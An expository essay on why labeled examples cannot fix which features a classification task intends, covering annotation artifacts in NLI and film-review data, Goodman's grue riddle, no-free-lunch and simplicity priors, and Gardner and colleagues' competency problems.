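# Why labeled data alone cannot determine which features a task intends

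## Labels, features and intended features

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to answer a question from examples that already have answers. The examples form a labeled dataset, a finite list of inputs, each paired with the answer that counts as correct, its label. A dataset for a spam filter, for instance, is a list of emails, each marked "spam" or "not spam". The program can use an email only through its features. A feature is any property of an input that a rule can use, such as the presence of the word "invoice", the number of exclamation marks or the hour the email was sent. From the examples, the program produces a decision rule, a function that assigns an answer to every possible input, including emails that nobody has written yet.

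Training searches for a decision rule that agrees with the labels. Agreement alone proves little, since a lookup table that stores the label of every email in the dataset and answers "not spam" to all others agrees perfectly. Practitioners therefore set some labeled examples aside at random before training, then measure how often the rule labels them correctly. The lookup table fails this test. But because the split is random, the training and held-out examples share the regularities of their common source. A rule that exploits any stable regularity of that source will pass, even if nobody intended it to.

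The people who set a task usually want the answer to depend on some features, called the intended features, and not on others. According to an argument with roots in the philosophy of induction, no set of labeled examples can determine which features are intended, because many decision rules give the same answers on those examples while relying on different features. Many of the examples in the debate come from two natural language processing tasks.

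### Film reviews and sentence pairs

In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) studied how to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They took reviews from an internet newsgroup and labels from the reviewers' own star ratings. Their basic features were 16,165 words, each recorded as present or absent in a review. The best rule that used only these features labeled 82.9% of held-out reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Lists of telling words that two graduate students chose by intuition, such as "dazzling" and "terrible", did much worse, at 58% and 64%. A third list, which the researchers made after looking at word counts, reached 69%. It included the word "still" and the question mark, which most people wouldn't think of as praise or blame. Sometimes no single word helps, as in "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which is damning but contains no plainly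 negative word.

The other task is natural language inference. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The standard dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with 570,152 pairs. In one pair, the premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the label is "contradiction".

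About 2,500 crowd workers, paid online, wrote the SNLI hypotheses. Each worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for each of about a tenth of the caption pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, so the labels are good by the usual standards.

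### Artifacts

Most people would agree that the answer in this task should depend on the relation between the two sentences. "The man is sleeping" contradicts nothing on its own. Yet Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it gave the right label for 67% of the SNLI test pairs. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and reached 69%.

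Poliak and colleagues then looked for the words responsible. For each word w and label l they computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

which is the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label. SNLI has three labels in nearly equal numbers, so a word with no bearing on the answer should score about 0.33. For "contradiction", the word "Nobody" scored 1.00 over 52 occurrences, "sleeping" 0.88 over 108 and "cat" 0.84 over 49.

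The cause is how the workers wrote the captions. To write a false caption for a picture of people doing something, a worker can say that the people are asleep or that nobody is there. Many of the photographs show dogs, so changing the dog to a cat is another easy way to make a caption false. The words "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect this comes from the workers' instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption. Length also helps predict the label, because neutral hypotheses tend to be long, while workers seem to have made many entailed ones by deleting words from the premise.

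Gururangan and colleagues named these patterns annotation artifacts. An artifact is a correlation between a feature and a label that comes from how the data was made and is not part of what the task should test. The fault is in how often the feature and the label occur together across the dataset, so each example can still be correct. "The man is sleeping," for instance, does contradict the premise about the inspection.

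Unwanted correlations can also come from the world. Wang and Culotta (2020) observe in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that the name "Spielberg" is correlated with praise in film reviews because Steven Spielberg has made many well-liked films. The name conveys no praise, unlike "enjoyable" or "masterpiece". The word "love" is a less clear case. Frees and Pollack (2025) report in *CausalSent* that its presence is associated with an 18.4-point higher chance of a positive label in a widely used set of 50,000 reviews, but they also quote a negative review that uses "loves" to describe the plot and complains about the acting.

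Held-out testing does not expose this problem, because the held-out reviews contain the same correlations as the training reviews. Wang and Culotta point out that a rule that relies on the word "Spielberg" may therefore lose no accuracy on them. The errors appear when the rule is applied to reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

### Counting the rules that fit

We can count how much the labels leave open in a small example. Suppose a film review has only three features: whether it contains "masterpiece", whether it contains "Spielberg", and whether it is long. Three yes/no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different inputs. Suppose also that the dataset labels four of them, shown in the first four rows below.

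| "masterpiece" | "Spielberg" | Long | Label | Rule that follows "masterpiece" | Rule that follows "Spielberg" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | positive | positive | positive |
| yes | yes | no | positive | positive | positive |
| no | no | yes | negative | negative | negative |
| no | no | no | negative | negative | negative |
| yes | no | yes | none | positive | negative |
| yes | no | no | none | positive | negative |
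| no | yes | yes | none | negative | positive |
| no | yes | no | none | negative | positive |

A decision rule must also give an output for each of the last four rows, where either output is compatible with the labels, so 2^4 = 16 rules fit the dataset perfectly. Two of them are in the table, and they disagree on every unlabeled input. Of the others, one outputs "positive" if either word is present, one only if both are, and one follows "masterpiece" in long reviews and "Spielberg" in short ones. On each unlabeled input, eight of the sixteen rules output "positive" and eight output "negative".

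The general formula takes the same steps. With d yes/no features there are 2^d possible inputs. A rule picks one of two answers for each, so there are 2^(2^d) rules altogether. A dataset with n distinct labeled inputs fixes n of those answers and leaves

2^(2^d − n)

rules that fit. Each new distinct input halves the number, and only a label for every possible input brings it down to one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, work with seven features, hence 128 inputs. With 64 of them labeled, which is half of everything there is to know, 2^64 rules still fit, or about 2 × 10^19.

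Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the result for any finite number of answers, not just yes/no. With k answers and N possible inputs, m of them labeled, exactly k^(N − m) rules fit the labels, and at each unlabeled input these rules divide equally among the k answers. A learner that picks at random among the fitting rules therefore does no better than chance on new inputs. In real tasks, the labels come nowhere near covering every possible input. Pang and colleagues had 1,400 labeled reviews in the film-review experiment, while the number of possible presence-and-absence patterns for its 16,165 words has 4,867 digits.

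The count assumes that every combination of features is a possible input and that two inputs with the same features never have different labels. Most of the surviving rules are absurd, so their number matters less than the two rules in the last two columns of the table, which a sensible person might well propose. A dataset like this one, in which two or more candidate features predict every label equally well, is called ambiguous. More reviews from the same source may not resolve the ambiguity. If "masterpiece" and "Spielberg" always occur together in that source, every held-out review falls in the first four rows and both rules score 100%.

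### Which feature is the intended one?

When two features predict the labels equally well, the labels cannot determine which one is intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules correctly classify these pictures and any held-out ones like them. One uses shape, another uses location, and a third uses the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Most people would say that shape is the intended feature. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the link between location and label. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended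 rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer it from the training data.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) also write in their textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that tasks are "not inherent to the data" and that humans define them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of bird photographs labeled "landbird" or "waterbird", in which the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is a distraction if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is the evidence and the body is the distraction. If every waterbird in the set has water behind it and no landbird does, the two tasks can have exactly the same images and labels.

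Whether a particular model relies on a feature is a separate question, which experiments can settle. A shortcut is an artifact or other unintended feature that a model relies on, so a dataset can contain an artifact that is not a shortcut for any model. Gururangan and colleagues thought that models for SNLI relied heavily on the dataset's artifacts. The best of the three models they tested scored 93.4% on the pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier had classified correctly and 72.7% on the rest. This gap suggests that the model relied on the artifacts, but the remaining pairs may also be harder in other ways.

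Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested reliance more directly. They trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once with part of the input and once with all of it, and got accuracies of 0.70 and 0.91. Then they took 300 SNLI pairs that looked likely to contain artifacts and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that ignored premises would have kept its old answers. The model trained on full input gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so in only 42%, so the paper's title overstates the result. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test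 by replacing part of each input with part of a randomly chosen example. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance depends mainly on the dataset.

Whether a shortcut is available also depends on the model. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a design that looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut, even with the same stars and moons and the same intention behind the task. Measuring which features a model relies on cannot establish that intention. A researcher can show that a model's answers depend on the word "cat" without knowing what the task is for, but to call the dependence a shortcut, the researcher must already hold that "cat" should not decide the answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) complain in *Competency Problems* that work on artifacts typically does not specify how to tell illegitimate correlations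 from legitimate ones.

Proposals differ about where the intention comes from. It might come from the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules that fit the data over others. A preference for simple rules would discard contrived ones, including "grue-like" rules, which match the natural rule on every observed case but differ from it elsewhere. Gardner and colleagues propose, as a general principle for language understanding, that no single feature should carry any information about the label when taken alone. Wang and Culotta use causal knowledge, counting a word as genuine evidence if one would expect it, all else being equal, to help determine the label. The intention might also come from a specification, a statement in words of what the task is and what the answer should depend on, or from what the annotators meant when they wrote the examples or chose the labels. Mucsányi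 and colleagues define the task as whatever factor people want the system to recognize in deployment.

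## The argument that many rules fit the same labels, and the reply from simplicity

The oldest of these proposals is that the learner uses its own preferences to choose among the rules that fit the labels. Philosophers developed it in reply to an argument that Nelson Goodman first made in 1946.

### Green and grue

Goodman started from David Hume's eighteenth-century account of prediction, which says that people who often see one kind of event follow another form a habit of expecting it, and that a valid prediction is one that continues a past regularity. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, first published in 1955, Goodman (1983) objects that some regularities create such habits and others do not. "Regularities are where you find them," he writes, "and you can find them anywhere." For example, every word that the audience at Goodman's lecture had heard so far came before the lecture's final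 sentence, but that gave them no reason to think that every word they would ever hear from him would come before it.

The best-known example uses two invented words, grue and bleen, and a future date t, such as 1 January 2030. An object is grue if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Bleen has the same definition with the two colors swapped. Neither definition requires an object to change color. For example, a grue emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031 has been blue all along.

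| | Someone observes it before t | Nobody observes it before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green object | grue | bleen |
| Blue object | bleen | grue |

Every emerald anyone has observed is green. Since all of them were observed before t, they are also all grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit all the evidence, but they disagree about the first emerald observed after t. Nobody takes the second hypothesis seriously, but it is hard to say why.

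The obvious objection is that "grue" is disjunctive, since its definition joins two unrelated conditions with an "or", while "green" is a plain color word. Goodman replies that this depends on which words we start with. If a community's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", its members would have to define an object as green if it is grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t, so "green" would be their disjunctive word. The objection that "grue" mentions a date fails in the same way, because their definition of "green" mentions the date too. Both objections assume that green and blue are the basic properties, which is the point in dispute.

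Goodman added this symmetry to Hume's problem of induction. The worry that the future might differ from the past was already old. Goodman showed that even someone confident that the future will resemble the past must still say in which respect, and cannot settle this from the form of a definition. Saul Kripke later used a similar construction to ask what determines the rule a speaker is following.

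### A grue-like rule for film reviews

The same construction works on any labeled dataset and does not need a date. Suppose that the rule "positive if the review contains 'masterpiece'" fits every label in a set of film reviews, and that no review in the set is longer than 10,000 words. Then the rule "positive if the review contains 'masterpiece', except in reviews of more than 10,000 words, where the answer is reversed" fits equally well. In general, if a rule fits the labels and no labeled example meets some condition, reversing the rule's answers wherever that condition holds gives another rule that fits.

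In the earlier table of eight possible reviews, the recipe produces all sixteen rules that fit the labels. Each is the rule that follows "masterpiece", with its answer reversed on some, all or none of the four unlabeled reviews. Reversing it on all four gives the rule that follows "Spielberg". As far as the labels go, "Spielberg" is related to "masterpiece" as grue is to green. But unlike grue, "Spielberg" is an ordinary feature that a learner might well pick up.

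Probability theory makes the point in one line. Suppose a learner gives every rule a prior, meaning a probability that the rule is the right one before any labels come in. If two rules both fit all the labels, each of them predicted those labels with certainty, so by Bayes' theorem

P(rule A | labels) / P(rule B | labels) = P(rule A) / P(rule B).

Green and grue predict the observed labels equally well, so the labels don't change how probable one is relative to the other. A learner that starts out treating green as a million times more probable than grue still does so after seeing a billion emeralds, and a learner that starts with the opposite ratio keeps that ratio.

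### The no-free-lunch theorem

What happens to a learner with no preferences at all? The no-free-lunch theorem gives the answer. In the version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), there are finitely many inputs and a finite set Y of possible answers, and every rule has the same prior probability. Whatever the learning algorithm and whatever inputs it trains on, its expected error on the remaining inputs is then

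(|Y| − 1) / |Y|,

where |Y| is the number of answers. That is 1/2 for positive and negative reviews and 2/3 for the three labels of natural language inference, the same as blind guessing. The reason is the count from the previous section: at every unlabeled input, the rules that fit the labels divide equally among the possible answers.

The theorem concerns only inputs outside the training set. Without that restriction, a lookup table would get credit for the answers it had stored. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that an algorithm's ability to reproduce its training set is typically not of interest, and that counting it might make the results misleading.

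The argument depends on equal priors, and using them amounts to assuming that the world has no patterns, though they sound neutral. Seven yes/no features give 128 inputs and 2^128 rules, and listing a rule's answer to each input describes it in 128 bits. Fewer than 2^118 descriptions are 117 bits or shorter, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than the full list. Nearly all the prior probability therefore goes to rules with almost no pattern. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives an example close to Goodman's, in which equal priors make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

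For this reason, the theorem does not prove that learning is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning can succeed only if we exclude such artificial cases, in which the labels on the training points are independent of the labels on all other points. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the no-free-lunch theorems treat the structure we find in the world as irrelevant, and so contradict our experience.

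The structure has to be assumed, and it is easy to assume too little. The *Treatise* cites a principle from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, that any hypothesis that does well on a large enough set of training examples will also do well on unobserved ones. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit every emerald seen so far, but they cannot both do well on emeralds found after t. So the principle is consistent only if someone has already ruled out hypotheses like grue.

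### The sampling gap, the coverage gap and the intention gap

Labels can fail to determine a task in three ways, and people who say that a model "needs more data" often don't distinguish between them.

The sampling gap exists because a dataset is a finite sample. In a set of twenty reviews, all the positive ones might happen to contain a semicolon. A rule that follows semicolons would fit, and a few hundred more reviews would expose it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents a theorem that gives the number of examples needed. Suppose the true rule is one of H candidate rules and the examples are independent draws from a single source. If the number of examples is at least

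m = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all of them is wrong on at most a fraction ε of further draws from that source.

The proof defines a bad candidate as one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of draws. The chance that a particular bad candidate gets m independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most H bad candidates, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is at most H × (1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to δ, solving for m and rounding up slightly gives the formula.

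Because of the logarithm, the required number of examples grows only with the length of the candidates' descriptions. There are 2^100 rules of exactly 100 bits, and about 7,400 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any of these rules that fits all the examples has an error of at most 1%. For rules of 200 bits, the number is about 14,300. If the candidates include every possible rule, however, the formula gives a number larger than the number of possible inputs, so more data closes the sampling gap only for a learner that has already restricted its candidates.

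The coverage gap remains when two rules differ only on inputs that the source never produces. Emeralds observed before 2030 cannot separate green from grue, however many are observed. Likewise, reviews cannot separate "masterpiece" from "Spielberg" if the two words always occur together in the source. Aaronson's theorem does not close this gap, because it guarantees accuracy only on further draws from the same source. Aaronson considers the assumption of a single source the theorem's most serious drawback, and compares the learner it describes to an undergraduate who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems. Closing the gap requires labeled examples from the region where the rules differ, such as reviews of bad Spielberg films.

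In practice there is no sharp line between the two gaps. If two rules disagree on one review in 10,000, a sample of 7,400 reviews will contain no such review nearly half the time. The theorem still holds, since a rule that is wrong on 0.01% of reviews is well within the permitted 1%. But that 0.01% could include most of the reviews a later user cares about.

The intention gap would remain even if we knew everything about the source. Suppose we had every film review that anyone will ever write, each with its author's star rating, and that among lukewarm reviews, those that mention Spielberg tend to have higher ratings. The best predictor of the ratings would then use the name, and more data would not change that, because the correlation is real. This predictor would suit someone who wants to forecast ratings, but not someone who wants to know what opinion the text conveys, since the name conveys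 none. Both people could have the same complete list of reviews and ratings, so although the list determines the best predictor, it does not determine whether the task was meant to reward that predictor.

A random held-out test is a good check on the sampling gap, since a rule that fitted the training reviews by luck will usually do badly on new ones. The test is useless for the coverage gap, however large it is, because the held-out reviews come from the same source as the training reviews. For the intention gap, the test can be misleading. A rule that uses the name "Spielberg" to guess ratings will score higher than one that ignores it, so a researcher who chooses by score will pick the first rule even if the second was intended.

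Labels still eliminate many rules. In the example with eight possible reviews, four labels reduce the 256 possible rules to sixteen. A single green emerald refutes "all emeralds are blue". The argument's conclusion is only that labels cannot rank the rules that fit every label. It does not imply that learners will adopt grue-like rules.

### Entrenchment, qualitative predicates and natural kinds

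Defenders of the learner's preferences can fairly reply that the argument so far describes a situation that never arises, because no real learner works from labels alone. Any program that outputs one rule out of many has a preference among them, and good preferences work. If all rules were equally likely, the best rule that Pang and colleagues found for film reviews should have done no better than guessing, but it did far better. People and programs also readily avoid grue-like rules. If a good learner's preferences eliminate every rule but the natural one, it matters little that the labels alone could not.

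The hard part is saying which preferences are good. Given Goodman's symmetry, a useful test of any proposal is whether it still favors green when we restate it in terms of grue and bleen.

Goodman's own proposal was entrenchment. A word is entrenched if people have often used it, or words that apply to the same things, in predictions they actually made. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none, so when the two hypotheses conflict, the one about green overrides the other. Goodman accepted that this makes the line between valid and invalid predictions depend on how people have described the world in words. On this view, a community with a long history of speaking of grue would be entitled to predict grue emeralds.

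*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) raises further problems with entrenchment. It is unclear how to count past uses, since a kitchen experiment repeated a thousand times a day would seem to outweigh one result from a particle accelerator that took twenty years to prepare. Entrenchment also seems to favor the wrong theory when science changes, because an old theory with many patches has a longer record than a simple and accurate new one.

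Rudolf Carnap, who replied to Goodman in 1947, wanted a distinction that did not depend on history. He called a property purely qualitative if we can express it without naming a particular object, place or time, and tentatively suggested that all such properties are fit for prediction. "Green" passes and "grue" fails if "green" is a basic word, but the verdicts are reversed in a language where "grue" is basic instead. Carnap tried to prevent this by requiring the basic words to stand for simple properties, which nobody can analyze further, but speakers of the other language would say that grue is simple. Richard Swinburne later improved on the idea by asking how we find out whether a word applies. We can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell that it is grue, whichever word we define from the other.

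Neither Carnap's test nor Swinburne's excludes the rule that reverses its answer for film reviews of more than 10,000 words, though that rule is as contrived as grue. It passes Carnap's test because it names no object, place or time, and it passes Swinburne's because anyone can apply it without a calendar.

In a 1969 essay, W. V. Quine held that the properties fit for prediction are those that group things into natural kinds, and that people recognize kinds through an innate sense of similarity. Two green emeralds look alike to us in a way that a green one and a blue one do not, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. Natural selection could explain why this sense is useful, since ancestors who grouped things badly would have made worse predictions and left fewer descendants. This proposal depends less on vocabulary than the others, because children have the sense of similarity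 before they have the words, but it depends on biology. Evolution may well have equipped people to notice ripe fruit, but it is much less clear that it prepared them to classify captions by entailment. Scorzato objects that quarks, which are central to physics, seem no more natural to an untrained mind than many grue-like concepts. One can also build an implausible theory from natural kinds alone by attaching a long list of exceptions to a crude general law.

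Deep learning has given this dispute a practical side. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses images altered so slightly that people see no change, although a neural network now labels them differently, for example calling a panda a "gibbon". Networks trained only on such images classified ordinary photographs well, which suggests that the alterations involve predictive features that people cannot perceive. These features are not natural in Quine's sense, yet predictions based on them succeed. Buckner warns against accepting them too quickly, because they may be artifacts, meaning products of the processing method. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is good evidence of where the light was, but it is not part of the scene. Whether to disregard an artifact also depends on the purpose, since the director J. J. Abrams wanted the flares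 in *Star Trek*. For Buckner, neither human perception nor predictive success is enough to decide whether we should use a feature.

### Simplicity

Most people who work on learning theory would give a different reason for rejecting grue, which is that the rule is needlessly complicated. The preference for simple hypotheses has the name Occam's razor, and there is a standard way to make it exact. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, defines the complexity of a string of symbols x as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it:

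K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) among programs p with U(p) = x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and U is a general-purpose computer that runs it. A string of a million ones has a short program, and a random string of the same length has none much shorter than itself. In a scheme that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, a program of length ℓ(p) contributes a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so every extra bit halves the weight.

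A simplicity prior replaces the equal priors of the no-free-lunch theorem with very unequal ones. If the shortest program for a grue-like rule is 20 bits longer than the shortest program for its natural counterpart, the natural rule starts out about a million times more probable. Labels that fit both rules equally well don't change this ratio, so the natural rule keeps its advantage for as long as both rules fit.

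But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so Goodman's symmetry applies here too. Hutter points out that changing the computer U changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but if two short rules differ by only 20 bits, a constant of several hundred bits could reverse which one is simpler. In a language with a built-in command for grue, it presumably would. Scorzato describes an extreme case in which someone gathers all of a theory's assumptions, however complicated, into a single new symbol Ξ. Any theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", which makes all theories equally simple in that notation.

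Aaronson defends simplicity by looking at how the number of bits needed to write down any hypothesis in a class grows with n, the number of bits needed to specify one input. A language with "grue" and "bleen" but no "green" might make the hypotheses ten times as long. If the language allows definitions, its speakers can define "green" once and reuse it, which adds only a fixed amount. In either case, changing the vocabulary hardly affects whether the length grows manageably, like n or n^2, or exponentially, like 2^n. The exception is a language with less expressive power, such as one that limits how deeply expressions can nest. Some hypotheses can become exponentially longer in such a language, but this reflects a real limitation rather than an arbitrary choice of words. Aaronson concludes that grue is a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated.

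In the formula for the sampling gap, the number of examples needed grows with the length of the descriptions, so an awkward vocabulary that makes them ten times longer requires about ten times as many examples. Speakers of the grue language could still learn, but they would need more data. This is a good answer to the suspicion that simplicity is entirely subjective.

The theorem does less to settle the choice between green and grue. It limits errors on further draws from the same source, and both hypotheses make no errors on emeralds observed before t. If both are candidates, the theorem's guarantee therefore covers both. The clearest mathematical justification for simplicity applies to the sampling gap, whereas the grue problem arises from the coverage gap. Aaronson grants that vocabulary could matter for predicting the color of emeralds, and says that complexity theory does not solve the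 riddle. He treats the question of why grue goes "against the grain of the world" as more about the world than about human concepts.

Scorzato claims to solve the riddle by adding a condition about measurement. A direct measurement gives a central value with a margin of error, and the region of error is convex, which means that any point between two points in the region also belongs to it. For example, a thermometer may read 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

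Suppose a scientist measures the color of a newly found emerald at about time t, with a small uncertainty about both the color and the time. On a chart of color against time, the two uncertainties form a single box. Translating the result into grue and bleen splits the box, because the same green stone is grue if the time was just before t and bleen if it was just after. The split shows that the scientist worked out grue from a color and a time rather than measuring it directly. A defender of grue could draw one large box around both pieces, which would make the measurement less precise, or keep only one piece, which would claim more precision than the instrument has. The remaining option is to postulate a new quantity that a device could measure directly. But objects that stay green across t still need the old quantities, so the theory of grue ends up with more assumptions.

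Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its assumptions in its shortest equivalent formulation in any language. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and make the same quantities measurable with the same precision. The measurement condition disqualifies "Ξ = 0" in general, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex margin of error. It also answers Goodman's symmetry, because we cannot choose what our instruments measure in the way we choose which words to treat as basic.

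This proposal depends less on vocabulary than the others discussed so far because it takes the minimum over all languages. It depends instead on the list of measurable quantities, which is harder to manipulate. Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose theories and knows of no counterexample to that description, but does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

It is less clear how much of this applies to text. A program reads the words of a review exactly, so there is no margin of error and no box to split. Scorzato has a second argument for cases in which the margin is not the problem. If nobody recorded when an emerald was first seen, then after t nobody can tell whether it is grue, and theories that need such unrecorded facts lose accuracy. That would count against a film-review rule that depends on a missing date. But a program can always determine exactly whether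 a review contains "masterpiece" and whether it runs to more than 10,000 words. The only objection to the grue-like rule here seems to be its extra clause. That will be enough for most people, and would be for most learners, though it again makes the choice of rule depend partly on the language in which we count clauses.

### Two natural features

Even if simplicity or one of its rivals excludes grue, more than one rule can still fit the labels. Consider a dataset in which every text labeled "yes" is a computer program with comments and variable names in Spanish, and every text labeled "no" is an essay in English. Both "is in Spanish" and "is code" fit all the labels. The two rules disagree about essays in Spanish and programs in English, but the dataset contains neither.

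None of the replies to Goodman favors "is in Spanish" over "is code", or the reverse. People have used both features in many successful predictions, so both are entrenched. Neither mentions a particular object, place or time. Both group texts that people find similar. Both have short descriptions, and if one is slightly shorter, a change of programming language could reverse the difference. Scaling does not help either, because it concerns how whole classes of hypotheses grow, and these are two fixed rules of similar size. Simplicity works against grue because a grue-like rule is a natural rule with something added, but neither of these features is the other with something added.

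A learner trained on these texts will still end up with some rule, and experiments can measure which feature a given model tends to use, but this is no evidence that the people who set the task wanted that feature. Sometimes the simpler feature is clearly the wrong one. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe Occam's razor as learning theory's answer to Goodman and then give cases where it leads to bad results. A program trained on twenty years of hiring decisions biased against women may arrive at the simple hypothesis that women perform worse. In another case, researchers reported that a classifier could pick out criminals from portraits with high accuracy, and a rebuttal found that it was going by whether people frowned. Neither rule is contrived like grue, and "frowns" is short, natural and easy to measure.

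No set of preferences among rules, including a preference for simplicity, can pick the intended feature every time if the learner is given only the labeled texts. Suppose one team wants a detector for Spanish and another wants a detector for code, and by chance both collect the dataset above. A learner given the same texts and labels produces the same rule for both teams or, if it involves some randomness, the same odds of each rule. But the teams want different answers on Spanish essays and English programs, so any single rule gives at least one of them wrong answers. The learner would need information about which team it was working for, which neither the labels nor a preference for simple rules provides.

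## The view that every single-feature correlation is an artifact

If labels cannot determine which features a task intends, someone has to supply that information another way, and one option is to supply it for a whole class of tasks at once. Gardner and colleagues assume that in any task that requires understanding language, no single feature should carry information about the label. Under this assumption, every correlation between one word and one answer is an artifact, or "spurious" in their vocabulary, and there is no need to decide word by word which correlations are legitimate.

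### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. The name alludes to the idea in linguistics that people can understand essentially any well-formed sentence of their native language, however unusual. In the formal definition, an input is a list of yes/no features x_1, ..., x_d, the label y is 0 or 1, and

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 0.5 for every feature i.

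The left side is the share of inputs with feature i that have label 1. In a task with three labels, such as natural language inference, each label's share should be 1/3.

The argument for the condition is that language is compositional. The meaning of a text comes from how its parts combine, and each part alone reveals little about the whole. A review that contains "amazing" might call the film amazing, call it "anything but amazing", or use the word sarcastically, so a competent reader considers the context before deciding. The smallest example of this dependence on context needs only two adjectives and the word "not".

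| Verdict in the review | Label |
|---|---|
| "amazing" | positive |
| "not amazing" | negative |
| "terrible" | negative |
| "not terrible" | positive |

If the verdicts "amazing", "not amazing", "terrible" and "not terrible" are equally common, half of the reviews with "amazing" are positive, and so are half of those with "terrible" and half of those with "not". No single word predicts the label, but the adjective and the presence or absence of "not" together determine it.

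In real reviews, however, people who write "amazing" usually mean it, and Gardner and colleagues grant that the word could be legitimately correlated with praise in a random collection of them. They reply that the correlation reflects how often people use the word in different contexts, and that its usefulness depends on the goal. Relying on "amazing" helps someone who wants to classify film reviews accurately, but the word is "a red herring" for someone who wants a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment, and for that goal the data should not reward relying on it.

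Exam writers follow a similar policy when they spread the correct answers to a multiple-choice test evenly over A, B, C and D, so that a student who always picks C will fail. The even spread implies nothing about the subject of the exam. The even split in a competency problem is likewise a property of a well-designed test of understanding, and naturally occurring text need not have it.

### How annotators' habits produce artifacts

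Data that people write or select will rarely satisfy the competency condition. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as rejection sampling, which draws examples and discards some of them. Suppose a writer draws drafts from an unbiased source, where the condition holds. Whenever a draft has feature i and label 0, the writer discards it with probability r and draws another. A writer who finds it unnatural to use "amazing" in a negative review, for instance, has a high r for that word.

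Let f be the share of drafts in the unbiased source that have the feature. Half of these have label 1 and half have label 0. Let A be the probability that the example the writer finally keeps has both the feature and label 1. The first draft is of this kind with probability f/2. With probability fr/2, the first draft has the feature and label 0 and the writer discards it, which puts the process back at the start. So

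A = f/2 + (fr/2) × A, which gives A = f / (2 − fr).

Let B be the probability that the example the writer keeps has the feature at all, with either label. A first draft with the feature and label 0 survives with probability 1 − r, so

B = f/2 + (f/2)(1 − r) + (fr/2) × B, which gives B = (2f − fr) / (2 − fr).

Dividing A by B gives the share of label 1 among the kept examples that have the feature:

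p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 1 / (2 − r).

Counting drafts directly gives the same result. Of 200 drafts that contain "amazing", 100 are positive and 100 negative. With r = 0.1, the writer discards ten of the negative ones, so 100 of the remaining 190 reviews are positive, or 52.6%. The share is 66.7% with r = 0.5 and 100% with r = 1. It doesn't depend on the word's frequency f, so the same reluctance skews rare and common words equally.

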